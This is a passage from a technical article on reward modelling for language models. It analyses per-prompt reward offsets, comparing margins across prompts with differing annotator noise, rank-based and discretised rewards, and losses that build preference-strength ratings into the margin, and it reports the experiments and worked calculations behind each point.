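| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

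Centring left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, and every confidence interval excluded zero. For the first Skywork model, it replaced half of the selected responses. Those it removed had an average rating of 3.31, and those it added averaged 2.65. The pair-trained models had the largest drops or close to it, even though their training loss did not constrain the offsets. ArmoRM and DPA had HelpSteer ratings in their training data, which may make their raw scores look better.

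Noise in the estimate of the reference average explains only a small part of the loss, since using twelve references instead of one reduced the loss by at most 0.06 points. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference average, choosing the fraction on half the prompts and applying it to the other half. The best fraction was zero in all but one case. Formulas that weighted the reference average and the distance from it separately did not clearly beat the raw scores either.

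The losses came from moving places in the selection from good prompts to bad ones. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided the prompts into thirds by the ratings of their responses, centring took 29 to 102 places from the top third and gave 28 to 91 more to the bottom third. With each reward model's ranking within prompts held fixed, the best possible division of places among prompts would have raised the average rating in this pool by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06. Both figures depend on knowing the ratings, including their random errors, so no real method could gain this much.

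The result held in two other pools with different measures of quality. One contained summaries of 500 news articles, scored by how many of the important facts they included. Centring lowered the score of the selected summaries for five of the six reward models, and four of these declines were statistically clear. The other pool contained responses to 541 prompts from IFEval. Centring reduced the share of selected responses that followed every instruction by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. A program checked whether the responses followed the instructions, so annotators' habits cannot explain the drop.

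WildReward selected HelpSteer responses with an average rating of 3.24, and centring lowered this by 0.17. Both figures are within the range of the six main models, so WildReward's advantage on user feedback did not carry over to the HelpSteer responses. Centring also lowered the average rating of the responses selected by two closed language models that scored responses directly, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

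### Training towards the right averages

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then tested whether better offsets improve selection. They trained two small Qwen3 language models as reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each, using three versions of the squared-error loss. The first kept the term for each prompt's mean rating, the second shuffled the mean ratings among prompts, and the third dropped the term. They kept everything else the same and ran each version with five random seeds. The table shows the results on 1,123 new prompts, where selecting responses at random would give an average rating of 2.85.

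| Model size and target for the mean | Average rating of selected 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, none | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, none | 3.20 | 74.2% |

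Using correct means improved selection by about 0.1 points over either alternative, and did so in every pair of matching seeds. The model with no target for the mean had the highest within-prompt accuracy at both sizes, so a developer who compared the three versions only on that measure would have picked a worse model for this task.

A second experiment used pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset in which several annotators rated each response. Training with correct means again gave the best selection, with an average rating of 3.22 for the larger model, compared with 3.16 with no mean target and 3.14 with shuffled means. This time it also gave the highest accuracy within prompts, so the models differed in more than the quality of their offsets. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs reached 3.04, which is 0.18 below the model with correct means. The mean target cannot explain all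 of that gap, because the squared-error model without one beat the Bradley–Terry model by 0.12.

### Why free offsets carry information

Oddly, centring can harm even a model that never had a target for its offsets. In the clearest case, from the HelpSteer2 experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained the version with no target for the mean and centred its scores, and the average rating of its selection fell from 3.18 to 3.02. The version trained on shuffled means lost less than half as much, presumably because its training had replaced useful offsets with wrong ones.

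The likely explanation is that one network scores every prompt with the same weights, whereas a table with a separate number for each response could give each prompt any offset. Each training pair moves the final layer's weight vector w along h(x,a) − h(x,b), the difference between the network's representations of the two responses. If responses that fail to answer the question tend to lose comparisons, w comes to subtract, say, 2 points for that failure on every prompt. A prompt whose four responses all fail to answer the question then scores 2 points lower than one whose four responses all succeed. This difference in offsets is reasonable, even though no label compared the two prompts.

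The same argument predicts where offsets will be arbitrary. Features that both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancel in h(x,a) − h(x,b), so these comparisons provide no signal for changing their weights. Any effect these features have on the reward comes from the starting weights or is a side effect of learning something else. In a real network the representations also change, so the useful and arbitrary parts of the offset do not separate this neatly.

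Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) offer two similar explanations in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, which they call speculation. Preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, which may push a network towards using a single scale across prompts. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also lose comparisons on almost every prompt, which would give prompts a common low point.

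One study showed that a prompt's average reward is partly predictable before any response exists. It took 4,000 prompts about coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the rewards for each prompt. A linear formula predicted these averages from a numerical representation of the prompt. On new prompts, it explained 46–59% of the variance for one Bradley–Terry reward model, 29–45% for a second and 22–44% for a third. Within single categories it often did worse, and on mathematics it sometimes did no better than predicting the category's average for every prompt.

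These results show that offsets vary systematically with the prompt, but not that they track quality. A reward model's scores would also be easy to predict if it arbitrarily added 5 to every response to a mathematics prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest expected reward, after allowing for cost. This worked well, but it isn't evidence that offsets track quality, because the offset cancels when language models are compared on the same prompt.

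Comparing average rewards with average ratings gives stronger evidence that offsets track quality. For the six main models on HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 across prompts. Even when they averaged the rewards of two responses and the ratings of the other two, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between the two halves of the human ratings. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlations across whole prompts fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Responses to the same original prompt still had similar scores, but those scores were now only weakly related to quality. The relationship with quality therefore seems to depend on how well a response fits its prompt, which a network can learn from ordinary comparisons.

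### Where learned offsets mislead

Reward models still separate prompts more sharply than people do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, this share was 0.34 to 0.64 for the six main models and −0.01 for human ratings (the estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance). On HelpSteer, it was 0.45 to 0.65 across eighteen reward models and language-model judges, and 0.26 for human ratings. Random errors by single annotators lower the human figure, and a rough correction raises it to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of the annotators.

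The near-zero figure on HelpSteer2 may be partly due to annotators rating the two responses to a prompt in sequence, which could have led them to grade each one relative to the other. If so, the ratings would contain little information about the overall quality of the responses to a prompt, even where that quality differed between prompts. The datasets also differ in their annotators and in the models that wrote the responses, so the ratings alone are not enough to determine how much of the reward models' variation between prompts is wrong.

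Centring HelpSteer2 scores by subtracting the score of the other response to the same prompt slightly raised their correlation with ratings for four of the six models. On HelpSteer, centring on the other responses to the prompt lowered the correlation for all six. Even on HelpSteer2, removing the offsets brought no clear gain, because the top 30% of responses by centred score had slightly to moderately lower ratings than the top 30% by raw score.

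Misleading offsets can vary with prompt length. For single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2, all 17 models tested gave lower average rewards to responses to the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings did not clearly differ between the halves. A filter based on raw rewards would therefore tend to discard responses to long prompts, even when annotators found them just as helpful.

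Absolute cut-offs also transfer poorly between datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26–35% in the other half, but 46–60% of HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Keeping a fixed fraction of responses avoids this problem, although the offsets still determine which responses are kept.

Offsets can also change the ranking of language models if the models answer different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski randomly assigned subsets of prompts to five language models and ranked the models by average reward. The ranking differed from the full-set ranking in 0 to 12 of 20 assignments, depending on the reward model. Centring did not reliably bring the rankings closer to those of a strong language-model judge, so it is safer to give every model the same prompts.

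Finally, a selection with higher ratings may not be better training data, since it can favour prompts that are easy to answer well. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected training data with raw and with centred scores, and the two selections shared only 30% of their combined contents. They then fine-tuned a small language model on each. Judges preferred neither model to the other, but each beat the starting model in only 50–51% of comparisons. Because training on either selection had so little effect, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference between them.

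## Comparing margins across prompts

Margins do not contain the offsets that make single rewards hard to compare, but they still depend on the noise scale, and annotators' judgements can be much noisier on some prompts than others.

### Noise that varies with the prompt

Let s(x) be the noise scale on prompt x. If the Bradley–Terry model holds on every prompt and labels are unlimited, the fitted margin is

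Δ = (u(x,a) − u(x,b)) / s(x).

Suppose one answer to a physics question is better than another by 1 unit of utility, and one poem is better than another by the same amount.

| Pair | Utility gap | Noise scale | Margin | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics answers | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| Poems | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |

Both margins are correct, but a reader who took them as strength of preference would think the improvement in physics was four times as large as the one in poetry. If the better poem were 3 units better than the other, its margin would be 1.5, and the physics pair would still rank first by margin.

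More labels would not help, because the choices on each prompt determine only the ratio of utility to noise. A single temperature would not help either, because the ratio between the two margins would still be four to one.

Reward margins are comparable across prompts as probabilities of choice if the reward model is calibrated on each kind of prompt, not just on average. Comparing them as strengths of preference also requires the noise scale to be the same on both prompts.

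### The same dispute in statistics

Social scientists have argued about this problem in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from other variables. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of a "yes" when one variable rises by one unit. A common derivation assumes that the outcome is "yes" whenever a hidden continuous quantity, such as a student's inclination to go to university, passes a threshold. The coefficient then estimates β/σ, where β is the variable's effect on the hidden quantity and σ is the relative size of the unexplained variation. Mood, in *Logistic Regression* (2010), concludes that researchers cannot compare coefficients between groups, countries or years without assuming that the unexplained variation is equal.

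Mood illustrates this with artificial data in which IQ and sex both affect who goes to university but are unrelated to each other. The coefficient for IQ is 0.80 when the model leaves out sex and 0.99 when it includes it. The effect of IQ on the hidden inclination is the same in both cases, but including sex leaves less variation unexplained.

In reward modelling, the missing variable can be the annotator's taste. Suppose every annotator has a margin of 1.5 in favour of the better answer to a physics question, so 82% of choices favour it. On a request for travel advice, the average margin in favour of the more detailed answer is also 1.5, but half the annotators like detail and have a margin of 3.5, while the other half like brevity and have a margin of −0.5. Only 67% of choices then favour the detailed answer. A reward model without information about who is judging will fit a margin of 0.73,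 about half the average individual margin.

According to Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, Kuha and Mills replied in 2017 that the problem of comparing groups is "largely chimerical". They argued that when researchers care about the yes-or-no outcome, the coefficients describe it correctly and the hidden quantity is only a mathematical device. In their view, researchers who care about the hidden quantity itself should try to measure it more directly.

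Tutz agrees that the coefficients can be interpreted without the hidden quantity, but objects that Kuha and Mills mostly considered models with a single explanatory variable. With several variables, the ratio of the two groups' noise scales can be estimated if at least one variable has the same effect in both groups. For reward models, such a variable might be a flaw that lowers utility by the same amount on every prompt. If a spelling mistake lowers the log-odds of being chosen by 0.8 in a physics answer and by 0.2 in a poem, the noise scale for poems is four times as large. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the mistake lowers utility equally in both. The assumption would be more plausible if several other flaws also had a quarter of the effect in poems, but people might care less about all of them in a poem.

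In *Logistic regression*, a follow-up to the earlier article, Mood (2017) blames researchers' interpretation of the coefficients rather than the logistic model, and advises them to choose a measure that answers their question. Effects on probability are often the better choice. In *Log Odds and Ends*, Norton (2012) finds that omitting unrelated variables leaves these effects largely unchanged. In Mood's example, the average effect of IQ on the probability of going to university is almost the same whether or not the model includes sex.

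Kuha and Mills's reply applies when reward margins are used to study choices themselves, such as predicting how often people will prefer one response or finding labels that contradict a confident prediction. Mood's warning applies when a developer wants to keep the pairs with the largest improvements or give them more weight in training. It also applies to reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards from many prompts. In the example with equal utility gaps, reinforcement learning would give the improvement in physics four times the weight of the improvement in poetry.

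### What a small margin can mean

A margin of 0.5, or a 62% preference for response a over response b, may come from two responses of nearly equal quality or from careless labelling. If 88% of careful annotators would prefer a, but 68% of the labels are random, a wins 62% of the time. People may also disagree firmly, with 62% always choosing a and 38% always choosing b.

With one label per pair, the three situations produce the same data. Asking the same annotators again would reveal firm disagreement, because everyone would repeat their earlier choice. In the other two cases, only 53% would do so, assuming that carelessness is random. Adding pairs with an obvious right answer would then help identify careless labelling. The distinction matters because a developer might ignore a near-tie and relabel a careless comparison, but respond to firm disagreement by having the language model ask users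 what they want.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked their preferences as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the paper infers their preferences from the differences in ratings. It calls a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

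The researchers read samples of these pairs and judged that length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Other common causes were formatting and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. Careless labelling does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreements.

They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on the majority's choice or on every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average probability the models gave to whichever response they scored higher.

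| Training labels | MultiPref, agreed preference | MultiPref, agreed tie | HelpSteer2, agreed preference | HelpSteer2, agreed tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 79% | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| All labels | 67% | 58% | 72% | 63% |

The predicted preferences were about as strong on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed on a winner. Training on all labels lowered confidence on both kinds of pair, so it worked more like a change of scale than a way of picking out disputed pairs.

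Majority votes also change what a margin predicts. Suppose 62% of individual annotators prefer response a, a margin of 0.5. The majority of a panel of five will prefer it 72% of the time, a margin of 0.95. If 88% of individuals prefer a, the panel majority will prefer it 98.6% of the time, which raises the margin from 2 to 4.2. A reward model trained on majority votes therefore learns margins about twice as large, which are correct for panels but too high for individuals.

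Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small margins could identify pairs on which annotators significantly preferred different responses. They measured how often a random disputed pair had a smaller margin than a random other pair, which would be 50% if margins were uninformative. The four Bradley–Terry models they trained scored between 44% and 49%. Two larger published reward models, tested only on MultiPref, scored 49% and 40%. Fitting a temperature would not change these figures. The scores may be below 50% partly because the other pairs probably include agreed ties, which tend to have the smallest margins.

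Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response and learn from every annotator's graded preference. At identifying disputed pairs, these models scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, which is better than chance but too weak to identify individual pairs reliably. They predicted preferences about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models.

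In a later test on four datasets with multiple annotators, Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on the share of annotators who preferred each response. As expected, these models' margins were smaller than those of models trained on majority votes. A smaller margin could still reflect either nearly equal responses or disagreement among people about them.

### Separating quality from disagreement with anchor labels

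Fang and colleagues' anchor labels, which record whether a response exceeds each of two quality thresholds, can in principle make this distinction. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal curve equals the probabilities of exceeding them. The standard deviation and mean of a response's perceived value are then

standard deviation = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂),

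mean = τ₁ + z₁ × standard deviation.

The table gives an example with thresholds of 0 and 1.

| Response | Exceeds 0 | Exceeds 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better physics answer | 99.9% | 84% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Worse physics answer | 84% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better poem | 77% | 60% | 1.5 | 2 |
| Worse poem | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 2 |

For the worse poem, z₁ is 0.25 and z₂ is −0.25, which gives a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 0.5. In direct comparisons, 92% of annotators would choose the better physics answer and 64% would choose the better poem. The anchor labels show that the difference in average value is 1 in both cases, and that the percentage is lower for the poems because people's judgements of them vary more.

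This works across prompts only if the thresholds represent the same quality on every prompt. A human annotator would need to apply the same standard of "good" to physics answers and poems. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of another model's scores, so if that model's offset or scale differs between prompts, the difference also affects the anchor labels.

The proof also assumes that anchor labels vary in the same way as annotators' choices. If a response's perceived value has a standard deviation of 2, repeated anchor labels should reflect that spread. In the experiments, each response received one overall score, either above or below a threshold. The estimated variance may therefore partly measure how hard the score is to predict from the text rather than how much people disagree.

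Fang and colleagues report that anchor labels reduced the correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations and usually improved accuracy. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, anchor labels from the language-model judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% with the Bradley–Terry loss to 80.4%, but accuracy on PPE, a benchmark of people's choices, fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The judge's scores contain information about which responses are good, so the improvement on RewardBench may come from that information rather than from separating the mean from the variance. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same anchor labels would have been a useful comparison.

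### Replacing scores with ranks

A developer can discard the sizes of the margins instead of trying to estimate each prompt's noise. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) used a Bradley–Terry model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then plotted each score against its rank among the responses to the same prompt. Evenly spread scores would have fallen on a diagonal line, but on most prompts the points were far from it, and the pattern differed from prompt to prompt.

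Balashankar and colleagues call this miscalibration, but a reward model can predict choices perfectly without evenly spread scores. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, for example, accurate rewards should too. The experiment does show that the same margin can cover very different shares of the responses to different prompts. This could be because responses to some prompts vary more in quality, because annotators are more consistent on those prompts, or because the reward model is wrong about them.

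Their remedy replaces the reward r(x,y) with

C(x,y) = the share of reference responses to x that have a lower reward than y,

counting ties as half. The reference responses come from the language model before reinforcement learning. With 100 of them per prompt, their bound implies that all the estimated shares for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones with 95% probability.

The new score lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the responses to each prompt in the same order. It stays the same under any increasing transformation of the rewards, even if the transformation differs between prompts, so offsets and scales no longer matter. If exact ties are negligible, the scores of the original model's responses are uniformly distributed on every prompt.

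Putting every prompt on the same scale also removes real differences between prompts. Suppose five reference responses to one prompt have rewards of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and five responses to another have rewards of −6, −1, 0, 1 and 5. On both prompts, improving from just above the lowest reference response to just above the fourth-lowest raises C from 0.2 to 0.8, but the reward rises by about 0.3 on the first prompt and about 7 on the second. If the larger margin reflects a real difference in quality, reinforcement learning on C will give too much weight to the first prompt and too little to the second.

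Ranks also limit how much a very bad response can lower the average score. Suppose the bold style of answering questions about drug doses gives a dangerous answer one time in ten. If its helpful answers beat 90% of the reference responses and its dangerous ones beat none, it averages 0.81. The cautious answer beats half the reference responses and scores 0.5, so training favours the bold style however harmful its dangerous answers are.

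Balashankar and colleagues can change this by transforming the ranks. For cases where an attacker may try repeatedly to get a harmful answer, one of their transformations is −e^(−10C), which gives most of its weight to the worst responses. The bold style then averages −0.10 and the cautious answer −0.007, so training favours the cautious answer. But a response that ranks below all the references gets −1 on every prompt, so an answer recommending a dangerous dose can get the same reward as a dull poem.

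They measured how often a larger reward model preferred their trained models' responses to those of the starting model. Using C as the reward did better than existing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as well on summarisation. Win rates depend only on which response is better, so they are a natural target when training on ranks. But a narrow win and an enormous one count equally, so win rates cannot measure what is lost by discarding the margins.

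### Comparing a margin with the spread among equals

The Ties section of *RewardBench 2* keeps some information about the size of margins without needing a unit. It contains 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers:

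(lowest correct reward − highest incorrect reward) > (highest correct reward − lowest correct reward).

Suppose "red", "green" and "blue" have rewards of 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2, and the best incorrect answer has 3.0. The gap is 1.2 and the spread is 0.8, so the reward model passes. Adding an offset to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the result, even if the multiplier differs between prompts.

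If the correct answers are equally good, their rewards should be equal, so the spread measures arbitrary differences in how the reward model scores them, not the annotators' noise scale. The test is also harder to pass on prompts with many listed answers, because each additional correct answer can widen the spread and each additional incorrect one can narrow the gap. The ratio of gap to spread is therefore not fully comparable between prompts, even though it has no unit.

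Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that the Ties criterion is too lenient. Once a language model gives only correct answers to a prompt, any remaining differences in reward are spurious, but reinforcement learning will still train the model on them. GRPO, a common algorithm, takes the rewards for several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average from each and divides the result by their standard deviation. The rewards for the three correct colours would become about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, and these values would be the same if the original differences were a hundred times larger.

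Their example of such oversensitivity is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah won the men's doubles together, but a widely used Skywork reward model gave Cabal −15.4 and Farah −19.3. Read as log-odds, this margin predicts that 98% of people would prefer the answer "Cabal" to "Farah". Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

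Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures that use a tolerance ε for small score differences. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response scores more than ε above a worse one. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other.

In their simplified model, no single tolerance makes both discriminative ability and specificity perfect, even when the reward model never puts a worse response above a better one. They assume that quality comes in whole steps, each worth k(x) points of reward on prompt x, and that the reward also contains an irrelevant part spread evenly between −k(x)/2 and k(x)/2. With a tolerance of ε steps, where ε is less than 1, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels of quality is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). The average of the two is highest at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 78%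 and specificity is 89%. The best tolerance in raw points is therefore two-thirds of k(x), which differs between prompts.

To reduce oversensitivity, they group responses with similar rewards and give every response in a group the same whole number. They score each response several times, each time with a random 2% of the network's internal signals switched off, and use the variation to estimate how likely two rewards are to be within Δ₀ points of each other. The table shows the effect on the prompts from the Ties section. For the two new measures, they rescale the rewards on each prompt and set the tolerance to about 10% of the spread of the rescaled rewards.

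| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Original Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 80.2% → 69.8% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.4% → 56.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 67.7% → 45.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 49.4% → 43.7% |

Before grouping, all four reward models separated more than half of the equally good pairs by more than the tolerance. Grouping improved specificity but lowered the original Ties score, mostly because a prompt fails if even one incorrect answer is in the same group as a correct one.

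The grouping method assumes that margins are comparable across prompts. The theory allows k(x) to vary, but Viswanathan and colleagues used one value of Δ₀ for each reward model, chosen on 13 handwritten prompts, and it was 10 points for both Skywork models. If margins were log-odds, a 10-point margin would mean odds of about 22,000 to 1, so treating responses that far apart as possibly equal makes sense only if the raw margins are much larger than the true log-odds. If the scale also varies between prompts, the same Δ₀ will group good answers with bad ones on some prompts and separate equally good answers on others.

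They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the grouped rewards and compared this with training on raw rewards. Across four reward models, three benchmarks and two penalty strengths, grouping improved accuracy by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. They counted the other 14 as unchanged, but each average came from only three runs, so even large differences could be within one standard deviation. For example, with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH was 51.6% with raw rewards and 33.4% with grouped rewards, because one of the grouped runs collapsed.

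## Losses that build strength ratings into the margin

A reward model trained only on which response won has to infer strength of preference from how often people agree. In some datasets, annotators also rate that strength directly, with labels such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Lambert notes that most developers discard these ratings and that no way of using them has become standard. The main methods subtract a number from the margin inside the loss, multiply the loss by a number, or soften the label, and they can produce very different margins from the same ratings.

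### Three losses and the margins they fit

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, turned each rating into a number m, the rating margin, and trained their reward model with the loss

−log σ(Δ − m).

With m = 0 this is the ordinary loss. With m = 3, the loss at a reward margin of 3 is 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss at a margin of zero, so training keeps widening the margin well beyond 3.

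Loss weighting leaves the inside of the logistic function alone and uses −w·log σ(Δ), with a larger weight w for a stronger preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which calls this loss Scaled Bradley–Terry, points out that a weight of 3 works like putting three copies of the pair in the dataset. To find the margin it fits, let response a win with probability p, and let w₊ and w₋ be the average weights when a wins and when b wins. The expected loss is

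−p·w₊·log σ(Δ) − (1 − p)·w₋·log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is now the reward of a minus that of b. Its slope is zero when p·w₊·(1 − σ(Δ)) = (1 − p)·w₋·σ(Δ), which gives

Δ = log[p·w₊/((1 − p)·w₋)].

If both sides have the same average weight, the weights cancel and the margin is the ordinary log-odds. The weights then affect only how fast the network learns the pair and how much the pair counts when fitting it conflicts with fitting others. If 70% of annotators choose a with an average weight of 2 and the rest choose b with a weight of 1, the margin is 1.54 instead of 0.85. Applying σ to 1.54 gives 82%, which is a's share of the total weight, not of the choices.

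The soft label q can also depend on the rating. The loss −q·log σ(Δ) − (1 − q)·log σ(−Δ) is lowest when σ(Δ) = q, so a pair that always gets the same label and rating ends up with a margin of log(q/(1 − q)).

| Target q | Fitted margin |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 |
| 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 0.65 | 0.6 |

Of the three methods, only soft labels have a finite optimum on such a pair. When annotators disagree, the network learns the average of their targets. If 70% choose a, 30% choose b and every annotator's rating translates to a target of 0.85 for the response they chose, the average target for a is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64, and the margin is 0.58. The prediction is below the 70% who chose a because uncertainty enters the target twice, through the split between annotators and through each annotator's softened label.

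### A rating margin on a contested pair

Suppose annotators choose a with probability p and give the same rating whichever response they choose. The expected loss with a rating margin is

−p·log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p)·log σ(−Δ − m),

and its slope is zero when

p·σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p)·σ(Δ + m).

The table solves this for a pair on which 70% of annotators choose a.

| Rating margin m | Fitted margin Δ | σ(Δ) |
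|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 81% |
| 3 | 3.29 | 96% |

The annotators' choices are identical in all three rows, but the slope of the loss makes the margin grow with m. With m = 3 and Δ still at 0.85, a label for a pulls the margin up with 90% of its maximum force and a label for b pulls it down with 98%. Since there are more than twice as many labels for a, the margin keeps rising until it passes m and the upward pull weakens. For large m the solution is close to m + log((2p − 1)/(1 − p)), which for this pair is m + 0.29. Most of the fitted margin is then m, the number the designer assigned to the rating "significantly better".

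Ratings have no natural unit. Lambert's example takes m as the difference between two scores on a scale from 1 to 5, so responses rated 5 and 2 have a rating margin of 3. If the annotators had used a scale from 1 to 10, the same opinions would have produced rating margins about twice as large, and larger reward margins too. With this loss, σ(Δ) also no longer predicts how often people will choose a. The true share can be recovered from the equation above if m is known, but m is unknown for a new pair until someone rates the responses.

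A temperature fitted afterwards cannot fully undo the effect. The next table gives the temperature that would restore the correct probability at three levels of agreement when m = 3.

| Share choosing a | Margin with m = 0 | Margin with m = 3 | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.55 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 3.29 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.08 | 2.3 |

A temperature of 3.9 corrects the middle row but gives predictions of 60% for the first and 79% for the last. The problem is worse when the ratings differ between pairs. If 70% of annotators choose the favoured response in two pairs, but everyone rates the first "slightly better" (m = 1) and the second "significantly better" (m = 3), the margins are 1.43 and 3.29. These margins could be sensible as measures of strength, but they should be equal as predictions of choice, and no single temperature can make them equal.

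### Pairs on which everyone agrees

The best argument for using ratings is that they can distinguish between improvements that choice frequencies cannot, such as the corrected spelling mistake and the corrected medical advice in Whitfill and Slocum's example.

For a single pair with a single label, the earlier calculation of how a margin grows during training changes only slightly. Gradient descent now obeys dΔ/dt = σ(m − Δ), and starting from a margin of zero gives

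Δ + e^(Δ − m) = t + e^(−m).

| Training time t | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.9 |

Late in training, the margin is about m + log t. The rating margin m raises the curve but does not stop its growth, so separable data still has no finite optimum. If the spelling correction has m = 1 and the medical one has m = 3, the medical margin eventually stays about 2 points larger. The ratio of the medical margin to the spelling margin still falls, from 1.6 at t = 10 to 1.25 at t = 1,000. Dividing both margins by a temperature that offsets their growth shrinks the 2-point lead by the same factor.

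Weighting the loss has a similar effect here, because a weight of w is like training for w times as long. A weight of 3 therefore adds about log(3) = 1.1 to the margin late in training.

A temperature fitted to a model of this kind reflects at least two things, the unit the designer chose for m and any overconfidence from long training, so a value of 4 could come from either. Dividing the margins by the temperature turns them back into rough log-odds, on average. That is the right unit for predicting choices, but the conversion discards the unit of the strength ratings. A developer who wants margins in the rating unit has no reason to fit the temperature to choices, and would have to check the margins against fresh ratings.

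### When the minority feels more strongly

The three losses differ most when annotators on opposite sides give different strength ratings. In the earlier joke example, four annotators in five prefer the joke by 1 unit of utility, and the fifth prefers the plain version by 9 units. Suppose the majority rates the joke "slightly better", which gives m = 1, a weight of 1 or a target of 0.65, depending on the loss. The fifth annotator rates the plain version "significantly better", which gives m = 3, a weight of 3 or a target of 0.95.

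| Loss | Fitted margin in favour of the joke |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.39 |
| Rating margin | 2.11 |
| Loss weighting | 0.29 |
| Soft labels | 0.12 |

Using a rating margin makes things worse, because the joke's lead grows despite the minority's strong objection. The slope of −log σ(Δ − m) can never be steeper than 1, so a larger m makes a label keep pulling over a wider range of Δ but doesn't raise its maximum pull. Four mild labels therefore outpull one strong objection at full strength, however large its m. The difference in ratings decides the outcome only when the two sides are equal in number. The reward margin is then (m₊ − m₋)/2, half the difference between the two sides' rating margins.

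Weights do change how much each label affects the fitted margin. With weights of 1 and 9, matching the differences in utility, the margin is log(0.8/1.8) = −0.81, so the reward model scores the plain version higher, and that version has the higher average utility. In general, if the weights are proportional to the differences in utility, p·w₊ and (1 − p)·w₋ are proportional to the total utility on each side, so the margin has the same sign as the average difference. However, a scale that stops at "significantly better" cannot express a weight of 9, and nobody has shown that annotators use such words in proportion to utility.

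This argument concerns what each loss fits when a pair, or a group of pairs that the network treats alike, has many labels. It does not show which loss trains the most accurate reward model.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

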